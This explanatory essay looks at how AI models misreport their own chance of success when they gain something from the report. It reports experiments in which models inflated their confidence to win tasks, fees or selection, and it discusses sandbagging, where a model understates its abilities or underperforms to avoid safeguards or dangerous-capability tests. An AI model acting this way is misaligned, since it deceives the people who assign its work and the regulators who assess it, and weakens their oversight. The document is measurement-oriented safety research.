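# Getting truthful capability self-reports from AI models that gain by misreporting them

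## Why a model may gain by misstating what it can do

A capability self-report is an AI model's statement, made before it attempts a task, of how likely it is to succeed. People are starting to use these reports to make decisions. A company may assign a software bug to whichever coding model reports the highest chance of fixing it. An overseer may let an agent act alone once its stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and a regulator may consider a model's account of its own abilities when rating how dangerous it is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes open markets in which agents bid for advertised tasks. The *principal* is the person or system that receives the report and decides who does the task. A principal who relies on self-reports needs a model that can roughly predict its own success, and an arrangement in which neither the model nor the people behind it gain by misreporting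 that prediction.

The second requirement fails in one of the simplest possible arrangements. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) describes this arrangement to show why it doesn't work. There is one task, which costs nothing to attempt, and each agent privately knows its own chance of success. The principal asks every agent for that chance, assigns the task to the agent that reports the highest, and pays that agent a fixed sum if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

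Suppose the sum is $10, agent A has a 0.9 chance of success and agent B has 0.6. If both tell the truth, A gets the task and expects $9, while B gets nothing. But if B claims 0.95, it wins the task and expects 0.6 × $10 = $6. B loses nothing by failing, so it can't end up worse off than if it had told the truth. A can see this too and claims 0.96, and the bidding continues until both claim 1. The principal then has to toss a coin, so A expects $4.50 and B expects $3. Neither can do better by lowering its claim, because it would lose the task. The principal's chance of getting the task done has dropped from 0.9 to 0.75, and the identical reports give it no information about either agent's ability.

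Paying only on success makes this scheme look safer than it is. The payment depends on the outcome, but the number the agent stated appears nowhere in it; that number affects only who gets chosen. (Porter and colleagues go on to repair the scheme with a kind of auction.)

The protocols AI agents now use to find one another come close to building in an incentive to overstate ability. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) examines two of them, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. An agent's listing gives a skill's name and input format but has no field for how often the skill works, so a provider can in effect only claim that it always works or say nothing. A provider that spends money on reliability publishes the same listing as one that does not, and earns no more for it. Errors also compound. If three agents work in sequence and each is right 85% of the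 time, the final result is right about 61% of the time. The paper's argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements.

### Belief and report

Here, a model's "belief" *p* is only the success probability that its own information supports, and *r* is the number it states. The outcome *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model over-reports when *r* is above *p* and under-reports when *r* is below *p*. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is hard even to define what it would mean for a language model to hold a belief, but nothing below depends on settling that.

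A model's report of its capability can be wrong because the model lacks information about its ability or because it misreports what its information supports. Suppose a model succeeds at half the tasks of some kind, has information that supports an estimate of 70%, and states 90%. The principal eventually sees a 40-point gap between claim and performance. Twenty of those points come from ignorance, since the model would have been wrong by that much even in good faith, and the other twenty come from misreporting. Better self-knowledge reduces only the error from ignorance, while changing the model's incentives reduces only the misreporting. Nobody directly observes the estimate that the model's information supports, so the principal sees only the total error.

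Models often misjudge their own abilities even when they have no incentive to misreport them. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of solving command-line tasks from the description alone. Every model was overconfident, by margins from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one. Models can also underestimate themselves. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) gave six models 93 software-repair tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of them, though Gemini had estimated its chances at 92.9% on average and GPT-5.2 at 63.2%. Fradkin and Krishnan then used a formula to turn the models' forecasts of success and cost into bids, and tested each model's bids against randomly drawn reserve prices. Gemini won 84.6% of its simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Nobody had offered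 either model a reward for a high or low estimate, but the result gives an idea of how much self-reports can affect the amount of work that equally able models win.

The cleanest way to separate the effect of incentive from that of ignorance is to tell the model its true probability of success, *p*. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) did this in *The Confidence Game*, using a simulated market where an agent collects a fee whenever a user delegates to it. A language model played the agent, and its prompt stated *p* for each task. The model still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

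### Calibration and discrimination

Even an honest report can be of little use, and it matters whether it lacks calibration or discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates, so a well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. *Discrimination* is how well the reports separate the tasks a model can do from those it cannot. A model can have either without the other. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% on everything, which makes it calibrated but unable to discriminate. Models C and D below illustrate this case and its opposite on ten tasks, with both models solving the same three and failing the other seven.

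| | Report on the 3 tasks it solves | Report on the 7 tasks it fails | Average report | Success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Model D | 90% | 80% | 83% | 30% | 1 |

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the share of pairs of one solved and one failed task in which the solved task got the higher report, with ties counted as half. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Model C ties on all of them and scores 10.5/21 = 0.5, which is chance. Model D gets all 21 right and scores 1. If D had reported only 75% for one of its three solved tasks, lower than for any of the seven failed ones, it would have scored 14/21, or 0.67.

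Values in that middle range are typical of real models, at least for confidence in answers they have already given, and they are worse than they seem. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated signal has an AUROC of 0.71, close to the average in the literature. Using that signal to withhold doubtful answers until the error rate falls from 25% to 5% also discards 52% of the correct ones.

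D can be more useful than C to a principal who has watched it for a while. C's reports accurately tell the principal to expect three successes in ten, but they don't help in deciding which tasks to hand over. D's reports are badly misleading at face value, but the principal can learn that "90%" means yes and "80%" means no, and relabel them accordingly. This works only while D keeps reporting in the same way, so incentives do the most damage when they change how a model reports. In the fixed-payment example, every report ends up at 1, so the reports lose their discrimination as well as their calibration, and relabelling can't recover it.

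### What counts as a gain

A language model gains from a report, in the sense used here, if some process favours that report over another. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, describe a report as "paid for twice", once for being accurate and once for what it authorizes. The second is the *allocation benefit*, which is whatever the model gets from being given the task, or from being spared it, apart from any score for accuracy. In the fixed-payment example, the model gets nothing for accuracy. The allocation benefit can take several forms.

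One reason is reward during training. Suppose a training run rewards finished tasks, but an agent may act only if it states a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent that honestly states 0.7 cannot act and gets no reward, so training pushes its stated confidence up. This can happen without the model knowing it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gain autonomy by clearing an approval bar. It proves that inflated reports arise for an agent that calculates what to report and, under stated conditions, for a network that does no such calculation and is only adjusted by gradient descent.

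The payoff can also be part of the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write code. Each contract earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. A model with a 40% chance of success should decline, since it would lose 20 cents on average. The money is imaginary, but a model that treats the scenario as real has a reason to care about it.

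Often the company that runs the model is the one that gains. In the market that Arghal and colleagues simulate, the fee is due whether or not the task succeeds, which is roughly how many paid services work. The company can raise the numbers the model reports by editing a system prompt or choosing one trained version over another, and the model doesn't control either choice. This can happen without anyone intending it. Arghal and colleagues note that tuning models on human feedback, an ordinary practice, already induces flattery and deception.

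The remaining possibility is a goal the model acquired in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish a model that pursues its grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect something else, such as its chance of avoiding modification. Their experiment shows that a model's beliefs about what its grader approves of can change its behaviour, but it does not show which of the two motives is responsible. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and others described one that rewards honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time after training on the first kind of document and 9% after the second. An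 earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The experiment tested promises rather than capability self-reports, but a model that keeps or breaks its word according to what it thinks the grader wants could presumably treat a stated probability in the same way.

### When a score can change a report

Announcing a new score therefore changes the reports of a model with fixed weights only if the model's input describes the score and the model reasons from that description. Otherwise, someone has to train the model on the score.

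Evidence is mixed on whether models reason about payoffs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, so that a model answers only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested a version of this on small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Abstaining earns *t* points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model that is 70% sure should answer at *t* = 0.5 and abstain at *t* = 0.9. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, while adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised it from 20% to 91%. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes, even when Moon gave them the probability of being correct, so poor self-knowledge does not explain the result.

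Barkan and colleagues found that models accepted or declined contracts roughly as a payoff-maximizer would, given the probabilities the models stated. A stated payoff can therefore affect a model's decisions, but this doesn't show that it also affects the probabilities the model states. Yamin and colleagues told models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest probabilities. The estimates from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed no more than they did when the same question was simply repeated. This is weak evidence that the models are indifferent to the scoring, because a model that was already reporting honestly would not have changed its estimates either.

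Training can change what a model reports even if the model doesn't understand how it is scored. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model on a score of this kind, called a *proper scoring rule*, which moves the model towards stating the confidence level nearest its true chance of being correct. Selection works more slowly and can inflate reports without changing any model. If principals keep choosing whichever model claims the most, the overclaimers get the work, and inflated reports can fill the market.

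### Claiming more and claiming less

So far, models have mostly had reason to overstate their abilities, because the reward was work, autonomy or a fee. They can just as easily have reason to understate them. Suppose the task in the opening example costs $7 to attempt. Agent B's expected profit is then 0.6 × $10 − $7 = −$1, so it is better off without the job. If its rival reports 0.5, B would win the job by honestly reporting 0.6, so it does better to report less than 0.5.

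A model may gain by understating its abilities when a report of high ability would lead to restrictions. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that is likely to solve at least half of a set of hacking exercises. A model with a 70% chance of doing so can avoid the safeguards by reporting a 30% chance. The aim of avoiding them may come from the model or from its makers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) considers the possibility that bad actors train a model to get past tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that understates its abilities may also deliberately underperform on the test itself, which is called *sandbagging*. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) warns that sandbagging could lead regulators to underestimate what models can do. The same model can have a reason to overstate a skill to a client who is thinking of hiring it and to understate that skill to an assessor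 who is classifying it.

Overclaims are easier to catch than underclaims. A model that overclaims tends to be given the task, so its claims can be checked against its results. If it states a 95% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks and succeeds on sixty, the overclaiming is visible. A model that underclaims tends not to be given the task, which leaves no result to check. Arghal and colleagues include this effect in their model, where an agent that expects to fail can protect its reputation by persuading the user not to delegate. Assigning some tasks regardless of the model's report supplies the missing results, provided the model then tries. Porter and colleagues leave agents that fail on purpose out of most of their analysis, but a principal worried about underclaims has to take them into account.

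Anyone building or evaluating a system that relies on a model's self-reports should first measure what the model knows about its own competence when its answer has no consequences for it, since incentives can't elicit knowledge the model lacks. The next step is to add stakes and measure how much the report changes. The size and direction of the change can help in choosing a remedy, such as rewarding accuracy, removing what the model gains by being chosen, or checking reports against performance on tasks the model did not pick, with safeguards against deliberate failure. Where nobody can check outcomes, the principal can compare different models' reports, and where the same models return for many tasks, it can rely partly on their reputations.

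## Measuring what a model knows about its own competence when nothing is at stake

To measure how far incentives distort a model's reports, a principal needs a baseline of reports the model gives when it gains nothing from either a high or a low number. Suppose a model overstates its success rate by 20 percentage points at baseline, and by 35 points when a high report wins it paid work. The payment then accounts for about 15 points of the error.

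### Taking the measurement

The tasks should resemble the work the model will later do, and someone must be able to check whether each attempt succeeded. The principal shows the model a task, asks how likely it is to succeed, and records the answer, *r*, before any work begins. The model then attempts the task in a separate session, where it can't see its estimate, and the principal records the outcome, *y*. The model has to attempt every task, including those it expected to fail, so that the principal can check its low reports too.

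Overconfidence is the average reported chance of success minus the actual success rate. A model that reports 80% on average and solves 55 of 100 tasks is overconfident by 25 points. With 100 tasks, chance can move that figure by about 10 points either way, and with 1,000 tasks by about 3. An average can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers often add the *expected calibration error*. They sort the reports into bins, such as 70–80%, and take the gap between the average report and the success rate in each bin. They average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more reports.

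AUROC measures discrimination, and the highest score a model can expect depends on the tasks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, and reports exactly those numbers. It will still fail some of the easier tasks and solve some of the harder ones, so its AUROC will be about 0.81 even though its self-knowledge is perfect. If it had a 60% chance on every task, it could expect no better than 0.5. Running each task several times gives an estimate of the model's chance of success on that task, and these estimates can be used to estimate the maximum AUROC.

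Reasoning models need an extra precaution because they write out hidden working before they reply. A reasoning model asked to predict whether it can write a short function may write the function in its hidden working and then report how good the result looks. It is then reporting confidence in a finished answer, which may well be more accurate than a forecast. But producing that report takes about as much computation as doing the task, which defeats the purpose if the principal is still deciding who should do it.

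Barkan and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. On short programming tasks, they turned off hidden reasoning and asked the model for its chance of success in a single attempt without it. They also used longer tasks that require a model to run commands and edit files over many steps, which no model can complete in its hidden reasoning. They acknowledge that switching off reasoning in the first method makes the model slightly different from the one people use.

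### Forecasts before any work

For the short tasks, Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that checks each solution with automatic tests. They told each model not to solve the problem and to reply only with its estimated chance of success as a percentage, then used a separate prompt to collect solutions. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which problems they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although newer and larger Claude models did tend to be better.

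The baseline was not perfectly neutral, because the prompt included a warning that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". If the warning had any effect, it probably made the models more cautious and lowered their estimates. With a neutral prompt, the models might have been even more overconfident.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a model can tell in advance which questions it will get right. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, as well as the newest that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2026 results on newer models are less uniform. The models in *Blind Spots* were all overconfident, but GPT-5.2 underestimated its performance on Fradkin and Krishnan's software-repair tasks. Subtracting the same amount from every model's estimate would have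 made GPT-5.2's less accurate, so each model needs its own baseline.

### Whether models act on their estimates

The probability of success that a model states might have little to do with what guides its behaviour. Barkan and colleagues tested this with the coding contracts described earlier, which paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for a wrong one. They picked 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and arranged them in sequences of nine contracts. They used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems once, so half of all the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one that accepted only those it could solve would make an average of $4.50 per sequence.

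For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned whether its code had passed. All the models stayed overconfident through repeated failures, but some, particularly Claude models, lowered their estimates substantially and made better decisions as a result. Greater general capability did not guarantee this improvement, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

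In nearly all cases, a model accepted when its estimate was above some threshold and declined when it was below, as a rational agent would. The threshold also shows how the model weighs losses against gains. Let *u*(*w*) be the value the agent places on having *w* dollars. At the threshold *t*, accepting and declining are equally good:

*t* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

An agent that maximizes its expected dollars has a threshold of 50%. Suppose an agent with no winnings so far accepts a contract only when its estimated chance of success is above 70%. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 · *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.3. The agent acts as if losing a dollar mattered 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which should have protected them from bad contracts, but they accepted bad ones because their estimates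 were too high.

This is some evidence that the stated numbers reflect what the models act on. But each model wrote its estimate before its decision in the same reply, so the decision may simply have followed from the written estimate.

One way around that problem is not to ask the model for a number. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The experimenters had already tested the model on every question, so they could check whether it passed on the ones it tended to get wrong. Eight of eleven models raised their accuracy by delegating on difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. The correlation between choosing to answer and having been right earlier never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge.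 Even that may overstate the models' self-knowledge, since they could have relied on surface cues such as the length of the question. The models tested are now old, but the method would work just as well on new ones.

### Estimates during a long task

A principal may also want to know partway through a job whether to let the model continue. For their longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix an issue in an existing codebase. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate after every call and a final one after submitting its work.

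All the models remained overconfident in their estimates even as they worked and learned more about the task, and several became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became significantly less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

Discrimination rose during the task for every OpenAI model except GPT-5.1. In the Claude Sonnet models, it rose at first and then fell below its starting level. These models quickly became confident on the tasks they would eventually solve, which widened the gap in confidence between those tasks and the rest. The gap then shrank as their confidence on the tasks they would fail gradually rose too. With such a model, a principal might do better to rely on an early estimate than a late one.

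Estimates from long tasks can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that a high estimate can coincide with success because the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the attempt is at a particular stage. An AUROC that pools estimates from every stage doesn't separate these reasons. Hathidara recorded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two text-based game worlds and a simulated online shop. The model's own confidence predicted outcomes at close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. A predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79 to 0.86.

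Barkan and colleagues removed much of this effect by comparing estimates made at the same step. Estimates made before the first step are even less confounded, since every attempt at a task starts from the same information. These advance estimates can separate easy tasks from hard ones, but they can't predict which of several attempts at the same task will go well.

### Picking the most confident agent

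A self-report can discriminate better than chance and still be a poor guide for assigning work. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited a system in which several copies of a model discuss a problem. In each round, every copy privately gives an answer and a confidence score, and the copy with the highest score speaks next. Because each score accompanies an answer, it should if anything be easier to get right than a forecast.

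The main test used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Its stated confidence averaged 79%, but 52% of its answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.72. Jiang and colleagues then repeated the audit with a biology test and with a second model, Google's gemma-4-31B-it. They also compared picking the most confident copy with picking one at random.

| Model and subject | Average confidence | Answers correct | AUROC | Correct when picking the most confident | Correct when picking at random |
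|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 79% | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 84% | 49% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In three of the four settings, the system would have performed better without the confidence scores. This is not very surprising for Gemma, whose AUROC was near chance in biology and below chance in mathematics. It is more surprising for gpt-oss in biology, where the scores did contain some information.

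The likely explanation is that AUROC compares answers to different problems, while the system has to choose between answers to the same one. If every copy is confident and right on easy problems, and hesitant and wrong on hard ones, the AUROC will be high even though the scores don't help to choose between the copies. In the main test, only 1,184 of 11,122 choices included both a right and a wrong answer. On those, the scores favoured the right answer only slightly, at 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate predictor of correctness, which raised the AUROC to 0.81 but was no better at picking answers. Its most useful input was the number of rounds the discussion had lasted, which is the same for every copy.

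The overconfidence was much easier to correct. Jiang and colleagues used past results to build a table that converts each stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level, while ensuring that a higher confidence never converts to a lower rate. On problems not used to build the table, this cut the expected calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. Before the correction, three quarters of the answers had a confidence of at least 70%, and 59% of those were right. Afterward, 14% of the answers met that threshold, and 91% of those were right. The AUROC hardly changed, because the conversion can't reverse the order of two scores. A principal with enough past results can therefore correct a model's overconfidence, but still relies on the model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right.

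### How often current models guess

The models of late 2026 differ widely on a cruder measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in which a model may decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis maintains the test, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines a "hallucination rate", in effect a guessing rate, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined.

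The rates below come from that page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does.

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
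| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |

A model can know a lot and still have a high guessing rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It got about 12 questions in 100 wrong and declined or partly answered another 9, for a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort got 58 right and about 5 wrong. Per hundred questions, Fable gives 21 more right answers than Gemini and about seven more wrong ones. Any model can reach a low rate by declining almost everything, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

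The rate also doesn't directly show what a model knows about itself. A model that answers when it has a 30% chance of being right might be unaware of its uncertainty, or it might have learned in training that guessing is worthwhile. The rate can change a great deal while knowledge barely changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. (Those figures come from an older set of questions, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, so they aren't exactly comparable with the table.) Carbon's rate differs between two settings of the same model. A baseline taken on last month's version, or at another effort setting, may therefore be a poor guide to the model a principal is about to use.

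### When incentives are worth designing

Weak discrimination at baseline is a more serious problem than steady overconfidence, because a principal can correct the overconfidence. If a model can't distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail, it can honestly report at most its average success rate, which the principal can measure without asking.

The kind of discrimination needed also depends on the decision. To decide which tasks one model should attempt, the principal needs reports that rank tasks. To decide which of several models should get a task, it needs reports that rank the models on that task, and the routing audit suggests that reports can do the first without doing the second. In both cases the reports should predict success better than the principal could without them, for instance from the length of the task or the model's record on similar ones. Asking the same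 questions again in slightly different words shows how much the reports vary when the stakes stay the same, and only a larger change than that is evidence that stakes have had an effect.

The baseline also limits how much it is worth spending on incentives. Take the model with a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, and suppose that each success earns the principal $1 and each failure costs it $1. Handing over every task earns an average of 20 cents per task. With perfectly honest and accurate reports, the principal would hand over only the first half, earning an average of 80 cents on each of those tasks and nothing on the rest, or 40 cents per task overall. The reports are therefore worth at most 20 cents per task, and a scheme for keeping them honest is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

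## Measuring how far stakes change the report

Once a principal has a baseline, a fair test of stakes keeps the model's belief *p* the same and changes only the payoff. The experimenter also needs to ask again with no payoff attached, to measure how much the report varies even without one.

Suppose a model reports 60% the first time, 64% on the neutral repeat and 75% when a high report would win it the task. The stakes account for 11 points of the 15-point rise, since the report rose 4 points on the neutral repeat. Over many tasks, the effect of the stakes is the average of *r*(stakes) − *r*(repeat).

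*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) makes a similar comparison for honesty about facts. It puts a model under pressure to lie about a proposition, then asks about it three times without pressure. If the three answers are inconsistent, it counts the model as having no belief to misstate. The same rule would help with self-reports. When a model's neutral reports on one task range from 30% to 90%, it is impossible to tell how far a report of 85% under pressure is from its belief.

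Describing a payoff also makes the prompt longer, which can change the report by itself. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models assigned higher confidence, on average, to the same piece of reasoning when the prompt contained extra context. The neutral prompt should therefore be about as long as the one that describes the payoff.

### Two ways to hold the belief fixed

The experimenter can tell the model its chance of success, so any other number it reports is a misreport. But the model then has no real task, and it may treat a number in a prompt differently from its own estimate, which it could more easily find reasons to raise.

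The alternative is to freeze an earlier statement. The model does some work and states its confidence, and the experimenter saves the work, the evidence and the number. The model then sees all of this again under each payoff and gives a final report. This uses real tasks, but the frozen number is only a stand-in for the model's belief. If training has already taught the model to exaggerate, the exaggeration is in both the frozen number and the final reports, and it cancels out when they are compared. The comparison therefore measures the distortion that the new stakes add, and can miss distortion that was already there.

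### A model that knows its chances

Arghal and colleagues took the first approach with gpt-oss-120b. The prompt described a two-round game with a user who can do each task herself, at a cost of 0.50, or pay the model 0.10 to attempt it. A completed task is worth 1 to her, so she nets 0.50 by doing it herself and, on average, the model's chance of success minus 0.10 by delegating. Delegating is therefore better only if that chance is above 60%. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on the current task, either 85% or 15%, and the model had to report one of those two numbers.

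The experiment varied how honest and how able the user believed the model to be, and how much the first round counted towards the model's total payoff. That made 100 situations and about 4,000 reports. The 56% mentioned earlier is how often the model reported 85% when its true chance was 15%. When its true chance was 85%, it reported 15% in under 2% of cases. It exaggerated on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations.

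The prompt invited this by telling the model "You are STRATEGIC", explaining that a strategic agent's report need not match its true probability, and asking the model to maximize its payoff. The 56% therefore measures what the model does when the prompt openly permits misreporting, not how often it would misreport unprompted. No condition kept the strategic role and removed the fee, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the fee.

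Two comparisons within the data help separate the effect of the payoff from the effect of the role. The model exaggerated on about 50% of hard tasks when the first round counted for 5% of the total payoff, and on about 65% when it counted for 65%. The role was the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes from the payoff. The second comparison uses the nine of the 25 combinations of user beliefs in which the theory behind the game implies that the user will refuse whatever the model reports, so exaggerating earns nothing. The model still exaggerated on about 47% of hard tasks in those combinations, compared with 61% in the others. It couldn't be sure of a refusal and may have been hoping for the fee, but a good part of that 47% could be the model playing the part the prompt assigned to it rather than responding to the payoff.

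How the model was asked mattered as much as the payoff. Arghal and colleagues ran the same 100 situations with several versions of the prompt. The model exaggerated on 86% of hard tasks under the plainest usable version and on 71% when it also had to predict the user's decision. The 56% rate, the lowest, came from the version that made the model write out its expected payoff from each report before choosing. Under that version, when the model's own figures favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time, so the exaggeration was at least consistent with its stated calculations. Because wording changes the rate this much, a comparison between two models is worth little unless both saw exactly the same wording.

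### When the model has to judge itself

Arghal and colleagues then gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions without any information about its chances. The model answered each question both in response to a plain request for an answer and a confidence, and inside the game. This produced 1,088 pairs of responses, covering 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
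|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but most of the increase came from worse answers. Confidence rose by 0.035 and accuracy fell by 0.061, so the fall in accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of the increase. Accuracy could fall because the model solved each question again inside the game, which meant the experiment did not hold its belief fixed. Arghal and colleagues tried shortening the game prompt, lifting its limit on reply length and removing its instruction to reason, and accuracy fell each time. Padding a plain prompt to the game prompt's length left accuracy unchanged, though that result doesn't show whether the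 padding affected confidence.

It is hard to say how much of the doubled gap the incentives caused. The rise of 0.035 might include some effect of the longer prompt. But a model that was answering less accurately should have become less confident, so 0.035 could understate how far its reports moved from an honest assessment. Keeping the answers fixed and asking again only for the confidence would settle this.

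The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers halved, and 56% of the reports inside the game were exactly 1.0. This loss of discrimination is more worrying for a principal, because correcting the numbers afterwards can't restore it.

On questions where the model's plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported at least 0.6 inside the game 65% of the time. That looks close to the 62% that the matching prompt gave when the chances were known. But these questions were selected for their low first reports, some of which would have been unusually low by chance and would have risen on any second asking. Estimating how many would require asking the questions a second time outside the game.

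### Competing for two places

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included that repeat. Six agents competed on each of 200 web-search queries: two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent found its material, then stated how confident it was that the material was relevant. A coordinator would use only the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The agents were reporting on finished work, which is not quite the same as forecasting success, but they had the same incentive as a model bidding for a task.

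Each agent reported again under three conditions, with the material and its first confidence frozen. Each condition produced 1,200 reports. In the neutral condition, nothing depended on the report. In the selection condition, an agent gained by being among the top two. The third condition kept that gain and added an accuracy score based on the Brier loss, (*r* − *y*)². An agent was eligible to cross the cutoff if its frozen confidence was too low for it to be chosen.

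| Condition | Average confidence, compared with neutral | Average distance from the frozen number | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral repeat | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and accuracy score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The first row shows why the control is necessary. With nothing at stake, the second report differed from the first by an average of 0.185. An experimenter who compared the selection condition directly with the frozen numbers would have found a distance of 0.387 and might have attributed all of it to incentives.

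When selection depended on the reports, nearly every agent that an honest report would have excluded claimed enough capability to be selected. Honest reports would put four of the six agents below the cutoff on each query, so if almost all of those agents report above it, the coordinator has very little basis for choosing among the six.

The accuracy score cut the average rise by about two thirds. By the distance measure, the reports were then only slightly further from the frozen numbers than on the neutral repeat. Yet half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. An average can hide this because an agent just below the cutoff needs only a small exaggeration to take another agent's place. Anyone measuring the effect of stakes should therefore count changed decisions as well as the average change in the report.

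The agents exaggerated less than their payoffs justified. Being chosen was worth 1 point. Under this score, an agent that overstates its belief by *d* loses *d*² points on average, so an agent that believes 0.3 and reports 0.8 loses 0.25 points on average and gains 1 if the report gets it chosen. If the others report honestly, almost any exaggeration that wins a place is worth it. When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed under the same score. Some of the restraint in the unaided experiment may therefore have come from poor arithmetic, so more capable models can't be relied on to show the same restraint.

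### How much a payoff in a prompt can show

These models read about a payoff and produced text that suited it, but none of them received anything. It is unclear how well this behavior predicts what a model does when its reports affect something it was trained to pursue.

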